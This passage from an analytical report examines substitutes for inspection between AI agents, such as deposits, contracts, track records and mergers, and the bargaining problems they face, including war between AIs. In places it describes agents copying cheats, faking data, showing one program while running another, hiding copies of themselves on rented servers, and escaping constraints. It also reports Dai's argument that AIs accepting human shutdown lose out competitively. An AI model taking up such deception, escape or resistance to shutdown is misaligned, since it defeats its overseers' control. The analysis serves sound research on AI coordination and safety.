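Cheating that spreads is a problem for any safeguard that relies on agents failing independently. Suppose 100 sellers share a fund to compensate cheated buyers, and each has a 2% chance of cheating in a given week. If they cheat independently, a fund that can pay six claims will be too small about one week in 250. If they have all seen a neighbour cheat successfully and the chance rises to 44%, the fund will receive an average of 44 claims and can pay fewer than one in seven. The percentages come from Vaid's networks and serve only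 to show the size of the effect.

The same problem affects track records, majority votes and evaluators. If a seller completed all its 3,000 honest deals before it first saw a cheat succeed, those deals reveal little about what it will do now. A buyer that orders the same table from five sellers and trusts the majority is well protected against one bad seller, but not against a trick that all five have learned. If an evaluator runs on the same model as the seller, it may accept the same excuse that led the seller to cheat.

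In Kandori's model of communities with changing partners, the fear of setting off a chain of cheating deters anyone from cheating first. Vaid's agents copied cheating because they had seen it, not because it had harmed them, so its spread does nothing to deter the first cheat.

A market could limit copying by publishing the verdict and a warning but not the details of the trick. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. When the public record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied the trick fell from 96% to 68%.

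### What a comparison with inspection would need

No study appears to have compared these substitutes directly with inspection. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work the study of games in which agents read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models exchange the programs that will play for them, which tests inspection without the substitutes. The experiments on partial transparency varied how much agents could see of one another, without offering them deposits or track records.

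A direct comparison would give the same models the same deals under each arrangement and combinations of them. To test inspection, each model could submit a short program that controls its side of the deal, and its partner could read the program before deciding. Tewolde and colleagues have published their code, so researchers could add this to the existing games.

The comparison would have to account for each method's drawbacks. Suppose contracts score 0.80 and reading code scores 0.95, but we deduct 0.05 per deal for using contracts and 0.25 for the computing time and disclosed secrets involved in reading code. Contracts then come out ahead, 0.75 to 0.70, although reading code prevents more cheating. Reading code could come out ahead in large deals, where its drawbacks are small compared with the possible loss. The experiment would therefore need deals of very different sizes, including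 some between agents that will never meet again.

Both sides of the comparison would also need realistic ways to fail. Sellers should be able to change names, buy praise, bribe an evaluator, and show one program while running another. Inspection would also have to cover what an agent has recently read. The agents in Vaid's experiments had the same weights whether they worked alone or saw a cheat that had been accepted, so checking the weights beforehand could not have told the two groups apart.

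To measure the pressure towards legible designs, the experiment would have to let agents pay to reveal as much of their design as they choose. If agents paid to do this when they had no other way to win trust, but stopped once they could put down a deposit, that would be direct evidence that deposits can replace legibility.

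## Which deals are too large or too final for these arrangements?

Deposits, fines and the loss of future customers deter an agent from cheating because it would lose something afterwards. They fail if the agent would gain more than it has to lose, or if cheating would make it too powerful to punish.

### The most a cheat can lose

Suppose a seller owns $1 million, counting the value of its future business, and a buyer pays it $10 million in advance. If the seller can hide the payment, even the certainty of being caught won't stop it from stealing the money, because it gains ten times what it could lose. The buyer can avoid this problem by placing a series of orders worth less than $1 million each, or by asking a richer company to guarantee the whole order.

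Neither solution helps if cheating can put the cheat beyond punishment. Let *r* be the chance of that, and let *L* be everything the cheat would otherwise lose. With *G* as the gain from cheating and *q* as the chance of detection, the deterrence condition becomes

*G* ≤ (1 − *r*)*qL*.

Suppose two AIs with armies each deposit $100 billion with a court that would certainly notice an attack. If an attack has a 90% chance of also giving the attacker control of the court, the deposit deters only as much as $10 billion normally would, and if that chance is 100%, no deposit is large enough to deter an attack.

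The prospect of future dealings can fail for the same reason. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. He points out that repeated dealings can't keep them honest, however long they expect to live near each other, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

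With the payoffs from the shipping table, an agent that cheats an honest partner gets 3 in that round. If it averages *x* in every later round, honesty earns at least as much when δ ≥ 1/(3 − *x*). If the partner survives and retaliates, *x* is 1 and the threshold is the usual 1/2. If the agent captures enough of its partner's resources to earn 1.5 a round, the threshold rises to 2/3. Once it can earn 2 or more without its partner, no chance of future dealings is high enough for honesty to earn as much.

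### Rolling a die instead of fighting

War destroys resources, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to Fearon, is that each side has secrets about its strength and an incentive to exaggerate it. Another is that neither can be sure the other will keep the settlement, which he calls a commitment problem.

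Wei Dai gives the example of two countries, A and B. If they fought, A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B on nine of the ten results. Each would have the same chance of winning and save $1 trillion.

But suppose B's territory is worth $20 trillion to whoever holds it, and A loses the roll. A gets nothing if it accepts the result, but can expect 0.9 × $20 trillion − $1 trillion = $17 trillion if it attacks, so it attacks. If B alone respects the die, its chance of losing its territory therefore rises from 90% to 99%. B has a reason to ignore the die too, because it can expect $1 trillion from fighting if it loses the roll, so the two sides go to war whatever the result.

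To make A abide by the die roll, somebody would have to hold more than $17 trillion of A's money and be able to keep it from A. Dai considers another deal, in which B surrenders without a fight and A compensates B for the one-in-ten chance B gave up, but A can take the compensation back once it is in control.

Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is a general problem. Whatever two sides are fighting over, a lottery with the same odds as the fight but no destruction would leave both better off. He compares this lottery to binding arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

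The two countries could also divide the territory. If A gets 90% of it, worth $18 trillion, it has no reason to fight for the rest, because it can expect only $17 trillion from a war. B's share is worth $2 trillion, twice what it could expect from a war. Neither side needs a court or a deposit to keep this deal as long as A's chance of winning a war stays the same.

### When one side is getting stronger

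Suppose two AIs, A and B, each control half of the available resources and care mainly about the long run. Each would have a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 10% of everything, so either can expect 45% of the original resources from fighting now. But A is growing fast and will soon have a 70% chance of winning. It could then expect 63% from a war, so B would have to give it at least that much to keep the peace. That would leave B with at most 37%, so B does better by attacking now.

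Both would prefer a permanent equal split to this war, but A would have a reason to break its promise once it was stronger. In Powell's analysis, this problem arises when power shifts a lot in a short time. If war destroys a share *d* of everything, a patient B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), or about 11 percentage points in this example. If A's chance rose only to 60%, B could keep 46% in peace and would not attack.

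To trust A's promise, B would have to see that A's design will make A keep it even after A becomes stronger, and that A can't rewrite that part of itself later. Reading A's goals would not help B, because both sides in this model already understand each other perfectly. An AI with a sufficiently legible design might be able to offer such proof, though a country has no obvious way to do so.

A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and Fearon suggests that this may have contributed to the war that followed. AIs could face the same problem if they bargain over chips or power plants, because the side that gains them could use them to become stronger.

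A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose whichever AI attacks first wins 60% of the time, and war again destroys 10% of everything. Each AI then needs at least 54% of the resources to be content with peace, and no division can give both that much.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build superhuman AI. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which gets there alone will become too powerful for the rest of the world to restrain. Other countries might then prefer to go to war beforehand rather than rely on its goodwill, even if it sincerely promised to share the benefits. The essay suggests better lie detectors for political leaders, or an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Both would require inspection, since a lie detector examines the leader, though it shows only what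 he or she intends today, and other countries would have to examine the AI to know that it would refuse.

### Merging instead of trading

AIs might avoid these problems by merging into a single party. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but find it harder to make managers and employees act in the owners' interest.

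Two AIs could avoid that last problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it everything they own. Trade would have to be enforced for as long as it lasted, but the two AIs would need to verify the third only once, while building it. Dai thinks verifying an AI during construction would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If so, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

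A merger saves more the longer the two AIs would otherwise have traded. Suppose enforcement takes 0.1 points from each side every round, like the check in the law merchant example. At δ = 0.99, this adds up to 10 points, so a merger saves points if verifying the successor takes less than 10 from each side. At δ = 0.8, verification must take less than 0.5. But AIs that expect to deal with each other for a long time can also most easily rely on ordinary repeated dealings. A merger has more to offer if the two AIs' relative power is about to shift.

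None of these substitutes can protect two AIs, A and B, that merge into a single successor. Suppose the successor serves only A's goals. B no longer exists, so it can't complain, retaliate or take its business elsewhere. A is gone too, so it has no reputation or future sales to lose and no use for a deposit. An outsider could try to punish the successor, but would face the combined resources of both AIs. B can protect itself only by finding the flaw before it hands over control.

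The original AIs don't have to read each other for this, because they can design the successor so that both can check it. But they need to know what it will do, not just whether it contains the agreed formula. *Values handshakes* quotes an example by the writer Scott Alexander, in which an AI that wants only paperclips meets another that wants only thumbtacks. Suppose they build a successor that values a paperclip and a thumbtack equally, and a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 900 thumbtacks. The successor will make only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would have done better to insist on a fixed share of the steel.

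Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could adopt the same combined goals, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. He pointed out that this might stop when only two groups ("borgs") are left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

### Exchanging a little at a time

AIs that don't want to merge can split a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side can steal much at once. *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (Sandholm and Lesser, 1995) studies exchanges between software agents without outside enforcement. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* (Sandholm and Wang, 2002) compares methods with and without a third party, and finds that what agents can achieve depends partly on how much they would lose by cheating.

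Suppose A has chips and B has power plants, and each side's goods are worth $10 million to their owner and $20 million to the other side. They agree to swap them in ten equal steps, with A going first each time. If B gives nothing in the first step, it saves $1 million but loses the $9 million it would have gained from the other nine steps. In the last step, B has no further gains to lose, so it takes the chips and gives nothing. A foresees this and won't hand over the last chips, so B has no reason to give anything in the ninth step either, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies to any series of deals with a known end.

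A deposit from B can prevent this, and it only has to cover the last step. If B would forfeit $1 million by cheating, A can trust it with $1 million of chips in the tenth and last step. In the ninth, A can trust B with $2 million, because by cheating B would lose both the deposit and the $1 million it expects to gain from the tenth. The safe amount doubles with each earlier step, reaching $512 million in the first. A deposit of $1 million can therefore support an exchange of $1,023 million in ten steps. If the goods are worth only 10% more to the other side, the same deposit supports about $16 million.

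For ordinary goods, this greatly extends what a deposit can do. But if the chips also made B stronger in a war, A would take a serious risk by delivering half of them first, because B might use them to seize the rest and recover its deposit. Each step must then be too small to give B a decisive advantage.

Gradual transfers can keep the peace in that case. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their strength. As long as small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly, the states never fight. Instead, the stronger state gradually takes more territory, each time asking for as much as the other will give up without fighting.

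Some things can't change hands gradually, such as the mountain passes and rivers Powell mentions, and gaining one can give a state a sudden military advantage. If both sides are patient and war destroys 10% of everything, a transfer leads to war when it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least about 11 percentage points. Powell considers such large jumps less plausible than small ones.

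A merger ends with a step of this kind, when the old AIs give up their last means of defending themselves. Dai has suggested making this safer by programming the successor to act for A alone if B fails to hand over its resources, and for B alone if A fails to. Neither would then lose by handing over its resources first. But each would have to inspect the successor to be sure it contains this rule. The rule also works only if the successor can tell whether the handover was complete, and an AI could secretly keep some money or a copy of itself on a rented server.

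### Keeping a balance of power

Two AIs could also stay separate and remain strong enough to punish each other. If one is growing faster, it could give the other some of its new resources so that the other has no reason to attack. Fearon notes that European states did something similar when they let rivals make matching territorial gains, a practice known as compensation.

The cost of staying armed can make this unstable. Suppose each AI earns 50 a year and spends 8 of it on defence, leaving 42. A war would destroy 10% of their combined income, and the winner would have 90 a year and no rival to guard against. With equal odds, each can expect 45 a year from fighting, which is more than the 42 it keeps in peace. The balance holds only if defence costs each AI no more than 5. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely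 might drive the United States to war.

Each side also has to know how strong the other is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed AI agreement between the United States and China that is meant to work even if each expects the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in data centres that both can audit. This replaces trust with inspecting buildings and hardware, which is probably easier than inspecting an AI's goals. But auditing the chips would not reveal a sudden improvement in the software that runs on them.

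### Who would build the successor?

If a neutral party built the successor, the two AIs might not have to trust each other during construction. But if the builder cheated, the successor might be too powerful for anyone to punish. The builder's past record would be weak evidence, since it would never have had so much to gain from cheating. The two AIs would have to inspect the builder, the successor or both.

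The two AIs could instead supervise the building of their successor together, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They would have an advantage over a buyer that has to examine a finished agent, because they can choose a simple design and check each part before it goes in. But if one AI is much more capable, it might propose a design with a flaw that the other can't find. The weaker AI could reject any design it doesn't fully understand, but the successor would then be less capable.

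A less drastic option is to remain separate and build a shared enforcer. In the discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario about rival AI companies, one reader describes an AI called Consensus-1 that uses a robotic police force to protect ownership rights under a treaty. With such an enforcer, AIs could use contracts and deposits again. But the enforcer would have to be stronger than any of them, so they would need to inspect it almost as carefully as they would inspect a successor.

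### How often would such deals arise?

Most purchases by AI agents are unlike a war or a merger. An agent that buys shipping tables can't eliminate the seller, and the courts and other customers will still be there after the sale. Even a very large purchase can usually be paid for in instalments or backed by a guarantor. If AIs remain under the control of people and companies that obey the law, they may never face a deal that puts one side beyond punishment.

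The argument about mergers also depends on abilities that AIs may never have. Today's language models don't keep their goals in a separate part that could be copied into a successor with an agreed weight. A merger removes the need for a court, but the AIs would still have to bargain over the weights and might fail to agree.

The history of war gives mixed evidence on how common commitment problems are. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war, and he notes that even in July 1914 European leaders did not reason that way. He thinks fear of a growing rival has mattered more, though probably in combination with other causes. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

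Mergers would be much rarer than purchases. A thousand AIs could merge in pairs at most 999 times before only one was left, while they might make millions of small purchases in a day. But each merger would put at risk everything the two AIs owned, and the loser would have no later deals in which to recover.

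## Do good substitutes weaken the pressure toward transparent designs?

Inspection may be the only protection in a merger, but an agent buying a market report can instead ask for a deposit, write a contract or rely on past dealings with the seller. It has no reason to pay more for inspection than the cheapest of these alternatives would cost. Demand for inspection, and with it the pressure on developers to build legible agents, therefore falls as the alternatives get better or cheaper.

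### What an inspection is worth

In the earlier example, buyers detect half of all made-up reports and the seller expects $400 of future profit. If the seller gains *G* by cheating, the smallest deposit that deters it is 2*G* − $400. Locking up that money for 30 days at 10% a year costs 0.82% of the deposit. Now imagine an inspector who can prove that the seller will never cheat, so that buyers stop asking for a deposit. The proof costs $100,000, a price chosen only for illustration. The two methods cost the same when

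0.00822 × (2*G* − 400) = 100,000,

which makes *G* about $6.1 million. The deposit is cheaper for any smaller order. For the $1,200 report, where the seller gains $1,000 by cheating, it costs $13.

Inspection looks better when many deals share the bill:

| Deals covered by one inspection | Cost per deal | Inspection is cheaper if cheating gains more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $6.1 million |
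| 10 | $10,000 | $609,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $61,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $6,300 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $810 |

For orders the size of the market report, the cost of one inspection has to be spread over about 7,600 deals. A model that thousands of operators use could reach that number quickly, provided the operators' instructions and tools can't invalidate the inspector's findings. But the findings stop being valid when the model changes. If an agent writes one report a month and gets a new model every six months, the cost is spread over only six deals, and *G* has to exceed about $1 million.

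Deposits get expensive when cheating is hard to establish. If buyers detect one made-up report in ten, inspecting for a single deal pays once *G* passes $1.2 million. If they detect one in a hundred, the threshold falls to $122,000. False findings against honest sellers also make deposits more expensive. With a detection rate of 50%, a false finding on 5% of honest reports lowers the threshold from $6.1 million to about $770,000. About 86% of the deposit's cost then comes from those mistakes and the rest from interest. A more accurate judge would therefore reduce the demand for inspection much more than cheaper credit would.

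Sharing the cost of an inspection across many deals doesn't reduce costs that recur in every deal, such as any extra computing a legible model needs. For large orders, the deposit costs about 1.6% of *G*, which here is the cost of the research that a cheat would skip. If a legible model needed 2% more computing than an opaque one to do the same research, the deposit would be cheaper however large the order and however many deals shared the inspection. When buyers detect only one fraud in ten, a legible model could need up to 8% more computing before the deposit became cheaper.

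A seller that can't raise a deposit will lose the order unless it can offer inspection instead. It would pay up to its whole $200 profit on the market report for inspection, about 15 times what the deposit costs a seller with money. Demand for inspection may therefore be strongest among poor newcomers, who are also the least able to pay $100,000 in advance.

Checking also takes time. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how much models refrained from checking one another in a stylised setting that penalised indecision. It reports that Gemini Flash checked everyone constantly, almost never reached a decision, and nearly always lost because of the penalty. The models were checking other agents' conduct rather than their code, but a buyer that reads code before every purchase could also take too long to decide.

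All these figures assume that a perfect inspection is for sale. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, an online discussion, compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, and argues that coordinating this way would require much better interpretability. Until interpretability improves that much, even large demand for legible designs could have no effect on what agents can buy.

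### Six grounds for trust

The most systematic comparison of the alternatives comes from Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, who sort the ways in which agents can come to trust each other into six models:

| Model | What the trust rests on | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, usually from a third party | A credential can outlast the good behaviour that earned it |
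| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence or attestation | It is costly, and a harmful action can have a valid proof |
| Stake | Money the agent can lose | It needs reliable findings of fault and favours wealthy agents |
| Reputation | Ratings and past dealings | It builds slowly, and rivals or friends can fake it |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | It also limits useful work, and an agent may escape |

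Hu and Rong conclude that no single model is enough. They recommend that platforms choose among four tiers of protection according to the harm an action could do. In the lowest tier, for public queries and drafts, an agent can rely on claims and whatever credentials are available. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions, a secure record and a small refundable deposit.

High-value tasks fall into the third tier, where each transaction needs fresh evidence, which can be attestation, a cryptographic proof or agreement among several validators. The deposit or insurance should match the worst possible loss, and the agent gets narrow permissions that soon expire. A good reputation may help an agent get onto the shortlist, but the agent must still provide the evidence. In the top tier, for tasks where lives may depend on the result, Hu and Rong add human approval, duplicate agents and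 limits that nobody can override.

None of these mechanisms requires one agent to understand another's goals. Proof comes closest, but Hu and Rong point out that an agent can correctly prove it carried out a harmful policy. For valuable deals, they recommend verifying each action and containing any damage, which leaves the agent itself opaque. They based this advice on an analysis of designs and did not test whether their proposed tiers prevent fraud.

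Limiting what an agent can do is another substitute for looking inside it, because the buyer then has less need to predict what it will do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a strict version. The client and the provider sign a formal contract, and a program called the Airlock, run by a third party they both trust, controls the agent's access to tools. The agent must submit a proof with each request, and the Airlock checks it before carrying out the request. If the contract caps spending on data at $300, the agent can't spend $301. The paper proves that the constraints hold for every agent, including malicious ones, without having to prove anything about the agent's reasoning.

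A guarantee like that removes much of the reason to look inside the agent, as long as somebody can write down what the agent must not do. Spending caps, bookings and access to documents are fairly easy to specify, but an instruction like "do careful research" is not. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* concedes that enforcement can't repair a contract that specifies the wrong thing. The construction also covers only one agent under one contract so far.

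*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes extending contract law to AI agents and argues that this removes "any dependence on AI agent benevolence or preference". It builds on a 2024 proposal by Tan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton to align AI systems through contracts instead of trying to infer what people want. If the claim held for every deal, contracts would eliminate commercial demand for agents with readable goals. But a contract enforced after the fact won't restrain an agent that can't be punished, and one enforced in advance covers only the actions its drafters thought to restrict.

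### When a good contract weakens trust

So far, this report has considered each alternative to inspection separately. The alternatives also affect one another, and economists have studied this most closely for formal contracts and informal trust.

In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed that a sufficiently effective formal contract can make every informal one impossible, even one that would otherwise have produced the ideal result. In their model, a firm promises its workers a bonus for good work that no court could measure, and keeps the promise only to protect its reputation. It can also pay by a cruder measure that a court can check. The more accurate that measure is, the less the firm loses by breaking its promise, because it can still pay by that measure after workers stop trusting it.

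The same thing can happen between two trading agents. Suppose each gets 2 per round from an informal deal, or 3 once by cheating. If a cheated partner will afterwards deal only under a formal contract worth *f* per round to each side, honesty is worthwhile when δ ≥ 1/(3 − *f*). Let δ be 0.8. With a contract worth 1.5, the threshold is 0.67 and the informal deal survives. With a better contract, worth 1.8, the threshold rises to 0.83, so the informal deal collapses and both agents have to use the contract. Each then earns 0.2 less per round than under the informal deal, even though the contract has improved.

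The effect reverses if the contract can't support trade by itself. Suppose a partial contract reduces the reward for cheating from 3 to 2.5, but the agents would still get only 1 without informal trust. The threshold then falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's 1993 working paper describes a related case in which a more accurate measure makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word.

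The working paper also describes what goes wrong when pay depends on the crude measure alone. Until 1992, Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. By contrast, Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece but added a bonus for qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In a typical year the bonus made up half of a worker's pay.

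Among real firms, contracts and trust seem to go together. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, surveyed managers about how their companies bought information services. They found that companies with more customised contracts also relied more on trust and cooperation, and that the combination was associated with better results. Zenger's explanation, in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, is that a contract leaves a company with fewer things to take on trust, which makes it easier to trust a partner with the rest. He adds that managers may play down the contract because it mattered most at the beginning, before they knew the other company.

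The survey is consistent with the model. A contract for information services leaves a lot open, so a company that lost its partner's trust could not rely on the contract alone. But a survey can't rule out that well-run companies are good at both contracts and relationships. Human managers may also value a relationship for reasons that an AI agent doesn't share.

Neither study dealt with reading a partner's internal design, but the same reasoning applies. If two agents could fall back on inspection after a betrayal, the threat of losing informal trade would do less to deter betrayal. Conversely, a strong contract that undermines informal trust leaves nothing to protect the parts of a deal it can't measure, such as the care behind a forecast. Some agents might then pay for inspection to cover those parts.

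### Deposits and records that call for inspection

Some substitutes work better when outsiders can see more of the agent. Insurance is a likely example. Suppose an insurer covers buyers for $10 million against cheating by one seller, and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. It has to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover expected claims. If an audit lowered its estimate to 0.2%, expected claims would fall to $20,000, so the audit would be worth up to $80,000 a year. The insurer might well make the audit a condition of cover, and would have more experience of buying inspections than someone who buys a single report. It would still choose the cheapest audit that predicted claims, and that could be just behavioural tests and a look at the operator's logs.

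Rerunning a task is a better check when honest runs give the same output. The validator needs access to the seller's model, instructions, data and settings, but the seller can then clear itself of a false accusation. Using the earlier numbers for the market report, reducing false findings from 10% to 5% saves an honest seller an average of $139 per order, so the seller could gain from a more reproducible system even if the system cost $100.

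A track record is also more useful if buyers know that the model behind it hasn't changed. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* proposes a system based on this. An agent must pass adversarial tests of its behaviour, and its weakest result determines how much it may have at stake in contracts. Its registration includes a fingerprint of its architecture and weights, and any change to either voids the certificate and requires the agent to retake the tests. Scores also decay over time. At 5% a month, an agent that scored 0.9 would fall below a threshold of 0.8 after about ten weeks, unless a random check had demoted it sooner.

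Each of these arrangements rewards some disclosure, such as logs, a fixed version or access for a validator. Developers can provide all of this for a neural network that nobody understands. The arrangements therefore encourage agents that outsiders can identify, test and rerun, and only a buyer who finds such evidence insufficient has a reason to pay for an agent whose goals others can read.

### Would separable goals win?

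Wei Dai has argued that competition will favour AIs that coordinate well. He wrote in 2019 that AIs would probably coordinate much more easily than humans, for example by merging, and that any safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must preserve this ability. This competitive pressure could work against safety. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so it would be at a disadvantage in a market that rewards mergers.

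One critic objected that an advanced AI might act as if it had clear goals without storing them anywhere another AI could read. The goals could be spread through a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. The critic also suspected that AIs might find coordination harder than humans do, because a program that breaks an agreement can copy itself anywhere in the world, while a person has a body and can't easily hide from the government.

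Dai replied that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals. They could then merge by combining those parts, although they would probably have to look inside the networks to agree on how much weight to give each AI's goals. Some AIs might not be able to separate their goals from everything else, but he saw no reason why AIs that could would not be nearly as intelligent. He argued that those AIs could merge and would outcompete the rest.

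A later reply questioned whether cooperation always gives an advantage. In evolution, organisms that cooperate avoid the harm of fighting, but selfish genes can spread by benefiting from others' cooperation without giving anything back. Dai answered that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism to ensure that it is mutual. He has also accepted that designers may have to give up some ability to coordinate to get something else they value.

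That trade-off seems to me to decide the matter, and nobody has measured it.

Suppose two agents with separable goals can trust each other completely, and a deal pays each partner 2 if they have that trust or a substitute works, and 1 otherwise. Separable agents earn 2% less than opaque ones on the same deals, and partners meet at random. With no substitutes, separable agents earn more than opaque ones once they make up about 2% of the population. If substitutes cover nine deals in ten, that threshold rises to 39%, and below it competition pushes separable agents out.

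Good substitutes can therefore stop a legible design from getting started, even if everyone would do better once it was common. The obstacle disappears if legible agents can seek one another out. It is also much smaller when only one side has to prove itself. Where buyers pay in advance, a single legible seller could win their trust in every deal and average 1.96, compared with 1.9 for its opaque rivals. If the substitutes cover nine deals in ten, such a seller does better than its rivals as long as legibility costs less than 5% of its earnings.

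### What the substitutes reward

Competition under the substitutes favours qualities other than transparency, starting with good behaviour where customers can see it. Suppose two agents sell shipping tables and each makes 25 cents on an honest sale. One always does the work. The other invents the data in the fifth of its tables that buyers can't check, which raises its average profit to 30 cents. Both get the same ratings, but the second has 20% more to spend on growth, so a market that relies on ratings would favour it. An inspector who could read its design might find the rule it uses to decide when to cheat.

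Another advantage for established companies is that they can lend their agents a lasting name that customers already know. This matters because operators can start and stop AI agents at will, as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out. A newcomer could narrow the gap with credentials that anyone can check, once there is a trusted public system for issuing them.

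Stable names may also slow improvements. Hu and Rong recommend that buyers reassess an agent whenever its weights or owner change, and put it on probation after a major update. If the probation costs a seller $50 in lost orders and the new model saves one cent per table, the update pays for itself only after 5,000 sales. The seller therefore has a reason to keep an old model running, even one with faults that the seller knows about but buyers haven't noticed.

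Deposits favour sellers who can borrow cheaply. Under the earlier assumptions, a seller who could gain $1 million by cheating on an order must deposit about $2 million. Locking that up for 30 days costs about $8,200 for a company that borrows at 5% a year and $32,900 for one that borrows at 20%, even if the two are equally honest. Hu and Rong therefore suggest small deposits for minor tasks and larger ones as the possible harm rises.

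### Signs of either pressure in today's markets

The protocols that agents use to deal with one another give some idea of what the protocols' designers expect customers to want. Hu and Rong compared three such protocols in November 2025. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, A2A, relies mainly on each agent's description of itself and on the security controls of the companies involved. The Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, from Google, PayPal and others, uses signed mandates that record what a user has authorised, such as a spending limit. A mandate proves that the user gave permission but doesn't prove that the agent reasoned correctly. ERC-8004 lets agents advertise which of the protocol's forms of evidence they can provide.

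These designs prioritize identity, permission and evidence of what was executed over explanations of how an agent makes decisions. Recent research has the same emphasis. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is explicitly meant for people who delegate to agents they can't inspect. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, language models negotiate and carry out their own agreements, which range from ordinary prose to formal code.

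The existence of these substitutes doesn't show that they have reduced demand for legible designs. Many of them barely operate, and researchers found no confirmed deployment of ERC-8004's Validation Registry. Developers also have no legible networks to sell that are as capable as the opaque ones, so buyers couldn't have chosen one. The same protocols could have emerged in a market with strong demand for inspection but no way to carry it out.

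Most current purchases are also too small to provide much evidence of whether substitutes weaken the pressure toward transparency. If a $100,000 inspection covered a million payments, it would add ten cents to each, ten times the median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data. Larger purchases would be more informative, particularly those from sellers that can't afford a deposit. If those sellers opened their designs to buyers more often than richer sellers did, that would suggest that deposits substitute for transparency.
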